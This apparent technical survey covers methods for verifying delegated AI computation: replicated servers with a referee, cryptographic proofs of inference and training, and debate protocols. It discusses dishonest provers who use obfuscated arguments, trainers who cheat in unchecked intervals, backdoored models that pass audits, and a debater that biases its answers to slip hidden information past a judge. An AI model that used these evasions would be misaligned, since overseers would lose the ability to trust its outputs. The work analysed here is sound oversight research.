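Tolerances are also harder to use in training than in inference. A small difference in one training step affects every later step, so two honest runs can diverge widely. Gensyn makes this objection to TOPLOC, another 2025 inference method that tolerates small differences.

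### The price of a cryptographic proof

A single server could avoid disputes by proving that its result is correct. In early 2025, Arun and colleagues estimated that a proof took at least 10,000 times as much work as running the program. One of their examples was Kaizen, the system presented in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024). *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that it takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image recognition network.

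That estimate is now out of date for inference. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved that a language model with 32 billion parameters had processed 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) correctly. The proof took 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Across his tests, proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as the computation. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that handles a model that has 400 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token.

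Solberg first converts the floating-point model to whole-number arithmetic, so these proofs cover the converted model, not the original. The converted model's most likely next token matches the original's 86.3 percent of the time. On two newer models, though, the conversion lowered scores on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic by less than two percentage points. The proofs take up 106 to 477 megabytes.

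Fine-tuning takes longer to prove. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, put the proving time at about 1,000 times that of the step itself, or two to four minutes per step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step. Both figures are for LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones.

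In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang cite an estimate that proving the training of a large model from scratch would cost 500,000 times as much as the training itself. They propose a design that would prove only randomly chosen parts of the run. They expect it to add less than 10 percent to the trainer's costs, not counting the proofs, but they have not built it and think a first version would take about three years.

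The next table compares these costs with refereed delegation. The figures for two servers include both runs and leave out disputes.

| Method | Task | Cost compared with one ordinary run |
|---|---|---|
| Two servers with RepOps | Llama-8B inference, 32-bit | 4 |
| Two servers with RepOps | Llama-8B fine-tuning, 32-bit | 4.5 |
| Two servers with RepOps | OPEN-1B training, compared with 16-bit | 13 |
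| Proof (Solberg) | inference, 32 billion parameters | 41 to 50 |
| Proof (Xia and colleagues) | LoRA fine-tuning, 3 to 13 billion parameters | about 1,000 |
| Proof (estimate) | training from scratch | 500,000 |

The models and baselines differ, so only large differences in cost are informative. For inference, a proof costs roughly ten times as much as a second server, and some customers may pay that to avoid depending on at least one server being honest. For training, a proof still costs hundreds or thousands of times as much as a second server, so customers could afford only refereed delegation for a long run.

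Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove the training by having the developer prove how well the finished model performs. The developer commits to the model, an auditor then picks test texts, and the developer proves the model's results on them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and this time does not depend on how long the training lasted. But the proof does not show which data the developer trained on, so a model with a hidden behaviour that the test texts don't trigger would pass.

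### What a verified result means

Gensyn says it has deployed Verde and RepOps in Judge, its system for checking AI evaluations in a prediction market. The announcement does not include the number of disputes or their cost.

It describes two ways to reduce the second server's work. A language model normally produces a text one token at a time, running the whole network for each, but a server that already has the finished text can check all the tokens in a single run. For training, the second server could rerun one randomly chosen interval between checkpoints instead of the whole run. With 20 intervals, this cuts its work by 95 percent, but a trainer that cheats in only one interval escapes detection 19 times out of 20, so the penalty has to be large enough to deter it.

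Verde verifies that a server ran the declared model on the declared input, or trained it on the declared data. Gensyn says that Verde does not detect hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. If the model gives a wrong answer to a question, every honest server will reproduce that answer exactly, and the referee will accept it. Similarly, Donaghy and colleagues note that a training audit can show which data went into a model but does not remove the biases the model learned from them.

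## Two competing provers and a judge who cannot recompute the step, 2020 to 2026

In Verde, the referee settles a dispute over neural network training by recomputing one operation. It can't do this if the disputed step is a fact about the world. Somebody has to make two proteins and run an experiment to find out whether they bind, and a careful person has to read a study to find out whether it is flawed. The referee can still get the truth by querying such a source, but each query takes time or money. Since 2020, researchers have studied how few of these queries a referee needs when two provers argue before it, and what happens when neither prover can find the error.

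### Choosing between two models with one experiment

In *Refereed Learning*, posted in October 2025, Canetti and colleagues consider a researcher with two AI models that predict how proteins interact. The researcher, whom they call the learner, wants to know which model is more accurate but can only give each one inputs and read its predictions. Checking a prediction means synthesising the proteins, purifying them and imaging them with an electron microscope. Two provers, one of them honest, offer to help.

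A model's loss is the share of inputs it gets wrong, weighted by how common each input is. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, the learner can, with high probability, pick a model whose loss is at most $1+\varepsilon$ times that of the better one. It makes a single ground-truth query and exchanges $(1 + 1/\varepsilon^2) \cdot \text{poly}(d)$ bits with the provers, where $d$ is the input length in bits. If the better model is wrong on one input in a million and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the chosen model is wrong on at most 1.1 in a million. When the loss also measures how far off each prediction is, the factor rises to $3+\varepsilon$.

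The next table shows how many ground-truth queries the learner needs with less help, leaving out constant factors.

| Help | Loss at most $\eta$ above the better model's | Loss at most $1+\varepsilon$ times the better model's |
|---|---|---|
| No prover | $1/\eta^2$ | up to almost every possible input |
| One untrusted prover | $1/\eta$ | almost every possible input |
| Two provers, one honest | 1 | 1 |

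For $\eta$ = 1 percent, the learner needs about 10,000 experiments without a prover, about 100 with one prover, and one with two. A single prover labels the 10,000 inputs, but the learner still needs about 100 labels of its own, hidden from the prover, to test whether the prover is lying.

The protocol compares the two models only on inputs where they disagree, because on all others they are both right or both wrong. Suppose the models answer yes or no, and the worse one's loss is more than $1+\varepsilon$ times the better one's. Leaving out the errors they share can only increase that ratio, so the worse model makes more than $(1+\varepsilon)/(2+\varepsilon)$ of the errors on the disagreements. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ that is 52.4 percent, and a random sample of tens of thousands of disagreements is enough to identify the worse model.

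Disagreements can be rare, however. If the models differ on 1,000 of $2^{40}$ inputs, random guessing finds a disagreement about once in a billion tries. The learner therefore asks the provers how many disagreements there are, and they settle the count by halving the range, as in the debate about prime numbers. It then draws a random number, say 618, and asks for the 618th disagreement in numerical order. It checks that the models differ on the input it receives and uses another count to confirm that exactly 617 disagreements come before it.

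### Why one real query is enough

The learner now needs the true label of every input in its sample. Canetti and colleagues prove that it can leave all but one of these queries to the provers. Take any protocol in which the learner queries a source of truth, and assume that the source always gives the same answer to the same question. Change the protocol as follows:

1. For each query, the learner asks both provers to make it and report the answer.
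2. If the two reports agree, the learner accepts them.
3. At the first disagreement, the learner makes the query itself.
4. From then on, it uses only the reports of the prover that was right.

The proof shows that every answer the learner uses is true. Before the first disagreement, the learner accepts only answers that both provers report, and one prover is honest. At the first disagreement, it gets the true answer directly and learns which prover is honest, because only that prover reported it. It can then rely on that prover's later reports. The learner therefore behaves exactly as in the original protocol and is right with the same probability.

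The last item requires a prover that is honest throughout; an interest in exposing its opponent is not enough. Suppose the true labels of five inputs are 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0. B reports 0 for the third, the experiment gives 1, and the learner trusts A from then on. A could now falsely report 0 for the fourth without risk. Canetti and colleagues point out that one more query removes this opportunity. At the end, the learner asks B which of A's answers was false and checks that one.

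The condition that the source always gives the same answer fits a careful experiment better than human judgement, because two honest provers who ask different people may get different answers.

The provers also do far more work than the learner, because they have to carry out the tens of thousands of experiments and find the disagreements among all possible inputs. Canetti and colleagues prove that any general protocol needs this search if it guarantees a loss within a fixed factor of the best. Their example has two models that each output yes on a single secret input, with a ground truth that matches one of them. To learn which, a prover must find one of the two inputs, which takes on the order of $2^d$ queries. Seeing the models' code does not help in general, because a fast method would also solve logic problems that most researchers believe take exponential time. The honest prover is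 efficient only in special cases, such as models that each depend on about $\log d$ known bits of the input.

### Counting the bits a judge reads

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits of a debate a judge must read to decide it correctly. Their basic protocol is for a circuit that both debaters and the judge know. As in doubly-efficient debate, one side writes out the whole computation and the other points to an error:

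1. Debater A, who argues that the output is 0, writes down the value of every gate.
2. Debater B writes the number of a gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. If A has given the output gate the value 1, B points to that gate.
3. The judge reads the gate number, A's value for that gate, and the values of its two inputs.

For a circuit with $s$ gates, the judge reads $\log_2 s + 3$ bits, which is about 23 bits for a million gates and 43 for a trillion. For example, a four-gate circuit computes the exclusive-or of two bits, with inputs 1 and 0. The OR gate gives 1, the AND gate 0, the NOT gate 1, and the output gate 1. To get an output of 0, A falsely writes 0 for the NOT gate. B names that gate in two bits. The judge reads A's value for the gate, 0, and the gate's only input, also 0, and rules for B because NOT 0 is 1.

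The main theorem is that judges who read $O(\log n)$ bits can decide exactly the functions in PSPACE/poly. These are the functions computable with polynomial memory and a polynomially long advice string that depends only on the input length $n$.

To show that $O(\log n)$ bits are enough, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start from the 2018 result that every PSPACE problem has a debate with a polynomial-time judge. That judge's computation can be written as a circuit of polynomial size. Instead of running the circuit, the new judge has A write out its gate values and B point to an error. B needs only $O(\log n)$ bits to identify a gate because the circuit has polynomially many gates.

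For the converse, a judge that reads $a\log_2 n$ bits has fewer than $n^a$ positions it could read, even if it chooses each position after seeing the earlier bits. The debaters can skip every round that the judge could never read, which leaves a debate of polynomial length. Skipping is possible because an honest debater can imagine some reply from its opponent and continue from there. The advice can be a table of the judge's next position after each possible sequence of bits, since that table also has polynomial size.

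The same reasoning gives a lower bound. A judge that reads $k$ bits depends on at most $2^k$ positions, so a function that depends on all $n$ input bits requires the judge to read at least $\log_2 n$ bits. Letting the judge toss coins saves at most three bits. Raising this bound slightly would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a proof that some problem in NP requires $\log_2 n + 6$ bits would show that its circuits have at least $8n$ gates, while the best bound they cite is about $5n$.

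They say the judge reads around 20 bits for a million-bit input, however complex the problem. This is too low for many problems, because the theorem allows a constant factor. For example, if the original judge's circuit has $n^3$ gates, the new judge reads 63 bits.

The count also leaves out most of the work a debate would take. Like the 2018 analysis of debate, it sets no limit on the debaters' computing power. It assumes the judge can check a gate at a glance, but if the gate represents whether a study is flawed, the judge still has to find someone to read the study. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power and queries about human values among their open problems. They also ask what happens if the judge is a language model, whose workings the debaters can't write out as a known circuit.

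### Errors that neither side can find

B can name a faulty gate only if it can find one. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano report that when they tested debate with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They had no remedy for these "obfuscated arguments", which they thought might limit both debate and amplification.

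For example, suppose A claims that 91 is prime. If it were, dividing $2^{90}$ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1, but the remainder is 64. B therefore knows that 91 isn't prime, although the calculation doesn't reveal a factor. A now splits the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. For 91, B can simply try the numbers and find 7. A similar test shows that the product of two secret thousand-bit primes isn't prime. But nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors on an ordinary computer, so both debaters know that one of A's claims is false but can't tell which.

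This breaks bisection, which works in refereed delegation because the honest server can always answer the referee's next question correctly just by rerunning the agreed program. In a debate, A chooses how to divide up the argument, and B may not know the right answer to any of the parts. B disagrees with the conclusion but can't tell whether it also disagrees with the half the judge asks about, so the judge has no known disputed step to check.

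The judge can't solve this problem by shifting the burden of proof. If B must name an error to win, A can win with a false argument whose error B can't locate. If B only has to claim that there is an error somewhere, it can defeat any argument, including a true one. Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem, but only by making A write out the full argument.

### Estimating instead of refuting

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, first posted in June 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues no longer ask B to find the error. B only estimates how likely each part of the argument is to be true, and A has to show that an estimate is wrong:

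1. A answers the main question, and B estimates the probability that the answer is yes. A earns a small reward that is larger on average the closer B's estimate is to A's answer.
2. A says whether B's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. B estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, including how they depend on one another. If this implies a different probability for the claim itself, A gains the difference if it named the right direction and loses it if it named the wrong one.
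4. A picks a subclaim, and the two repeat items 2 to 4 for it.
5. At the last level, a human judgement replaces B's estimates.

After the opening reward, whatever A gains B loses, and the amounts grow at each level.

Suppose A claims that a large number is prime and divides the possible factors into ten ranges. One range contains the smaller factor, but neither debater knows which. B says that each range has a 90 percent chance of being free of factors, and that exactly one contains a factor. These estimates fit B's view that the number is not prime. A picks a range and says that 90 percent is too low. Nine times out of ten A is right and gains 0.1, and the tenth time it loses 0.9, so on average it gains nothing.

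B could give the same estimates if the number were prime. An honest A would then gain only 0.1 for showing that a range contains no factor, even though B had denied the whole claim. Small lies about the subclaims can therefore add up to a big lie about the conclusion. To limit this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require arguments to be $\rho$-stable, meaning that whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most $\epsilon$ of being judged wrongly, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$.

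The argument about ten ranges has $\rho = 10$, because a single error overturns it. A majority vote can be much more stable. If 60 of 90 studies support a drug, at least 15 of those 60 must be wrong before the majority disappears. If each is wrong with probability $\epsilon$, the expected number of wrong ones is $60\epsilon$, so the probability of 15 or more is at most $60\epsilon/15 = 4\epsilon$, and $\rho = 4$. If 50 of 99 studies support the drug, one error is enough to remove the majority, so $\rho = 50$.

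The theorem covers arguments with $d$ levels and $q$ subclaims at each split. If A can answer every subclaim correctly and the argument is $\rho$-stable, an honest A earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average, whatever B does. Conversely, for every strategy of A there is a strategy for B that keeps A's average earnings to at most

$$\frac{\Pr(A \text{ answers correctly})}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta.$$

So A earns the most by answering correctly. B repeatedly adjusts its estimates against A's behaviour until A can't distinguish them from the truth.

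B's work in the proof is comparable to A's only when each split has few subclaims, because it grows with $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims per split. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims and more than $10^{81}$ for 90 studies. B's work also grows with $1/\eta^2$, and $\eta$ must be smaller than the honest reward, which is 1/256 for $\rho = 4$ and three levels. The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and B's strategy depends on A's. A true claim also loses if A can find only unstable arguments for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this for the sake of safety, since the protocol can't distinguish a true unstable argument from a false one.

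The original version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability with conditional probabilities. Chen, Li and Xun found the error and became coauthors, and the July 2026 version corrects the definition.

### Picking a subclaim at random

In October 2026, Li and colleagues gave a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. They noticed that stability is the same quantity as fractional block sensitivity, which complexity theorists use to measure how many questions it takes to check an untrusted proof. A splits the claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. B calculates $\rho$ for these answers, and A loses at once if $\rho$ exceeds an agreed limit. Otherwise B picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues with that subclaim. At the last level, a person judges the remaining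 subclaim.

With 60 of 90 studies, B picks one of the 60 that A says support the drug. If A's conclusion is false, at least 15 of those 60 do not support it, so B has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking one that doesn't. In general, a false claim leads to a false subclaim with probability at least $1/\rho$, so after $d$ levels the judge catches A with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. An honest A with a stable argument always wins. For $\rho = 4$ and three levels, the bound is 1/64, and 293 repetitions raise it to 99 percent. Each repetition takes one human judgement, whereas an argument with three levels and 90 subclaims per split has 729,000 subclaims at the bottom level.

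Unlike the 2025 protocol, this one works for each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. If the argument has sensitivity $\rho$ at every level and a different question at each end point, the judge and an honest B together still need a number of judgements proportional to $\rho^d$, counting B's own predictions of what people would say. This is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, where the judge asks only one person but B works through the whole argument.

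B, the second debater, no longer needs to know whether any subclaim is true. It solves an optimisation problem and makes a random choice, and a trusted program could do both if each split has few enough subclaims. The proof of the lower bound even treats B and the judge as a single party. The guarantee for arguments of this kind therefore doesn't depend on B's knowledge of the subject.

### Doing without the second prover

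*How to Avoid Debate*, from July 2026, uses one prover instead of two. Chen and colleagues call a computation $\varepsilon$-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers are wrong. The oracle may be human judgement or a database. Their simplest theorem shows that, for robust computations with log-space uniform circuits whose oracle questions don't depend on earlier answers, a single prover can convince the judge of the result with an error of at most $2^{-\sigma}$, while the judge asks the oracle only $O(\sigma/\varepsilon)$ questions. The prover may have unlimited computing power. If questions depend on earlier answers through $k$ levels, the judge asks about $k$ times as many.

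A version that relies on a collision-resistant hash is easier to follow. The prover commits to all the questions and answers with a Merkle tree, then uses Kilian's 1992 protocol to prove that these answers lead to the claimed result. The judge picks some entries at random, has the prover open them, and asks the oracle those questions directly. In the example of 60 out of 90 studies, a false conclusion requires at least 15 wrong answers, so each random check finds one with probability at least 1/6, and 26 checks catch the prover with 99 percent probability. Li and colleagues sample only from the 60 favourable answers, which reduces the number of checks to 17, and this saving does not depend on having a second prover.

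The robustness assumption is strong because it has to hold for every input. A review in which 50 of 99 studies support the drug, for example, does not satisfy it. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover protocol of this kind can work for all computations. If a conclusion requires 10,000 studies to be sound and one isn't, a judge with a single prover has to check nearly all of them to be confident of finding it. An honest second prover that can evaluate every study names the flawed one, and the judge checks only that one. A second prover is therefore most valuable when a rare error decides the result and the prover can find it, but those are exactly the cases in which obfuscated arguments defeat it.

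Chen and colleagues also consider oracles whose answers are values of a low-degree polynomial. With these oracles, the judge needs only one query, and the computation doesn't have to be robust. The low-degree requirement rules out human judgement but could suit a database, which has a low-degree extension. Someone must still evaluate that extension at a random point, which generally means reading the entire database.

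### What else a winning argument can convey

Even when a debate always reaches the right verdict, the debaters can still choose how to argue. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) examines what a debater can do with that choice. In its example, a debater can prove that a bridge is unsafe while selecting evidence that also makes the judge suspect neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about.

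In one version of doubly-efficient debate, prover A states a probability for each step, and prover B can object only if the error is large enough to prove. Theorems about this version establish that A can shade its probabilities slightly without changing its chance of winning by more than about 1.3 percentage points. Over a long debate, these small deviations can convey substantial information about a hidden hypothesis. The result assumes an honest opponent, a task in which small errors in the steps have a limited effect on the outcome, steps that are genuinely uncertain, and a judge who does not already know the hidden fact.

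Holland and colleagues propose letting B object to a run of small deviations in the same direction, each too small to challenge alone. This reduces how far A can bias the transcript without losing, but the judge has to check a series of steps instead of one, and the transcript still isn't neutral. An honest opponent can therefore protect the verdict without controlling everything else the judge learns. The 2011 protocol gives an honest server no such freedom, because each configuration has only one correct commitment and the program has only one correct output.
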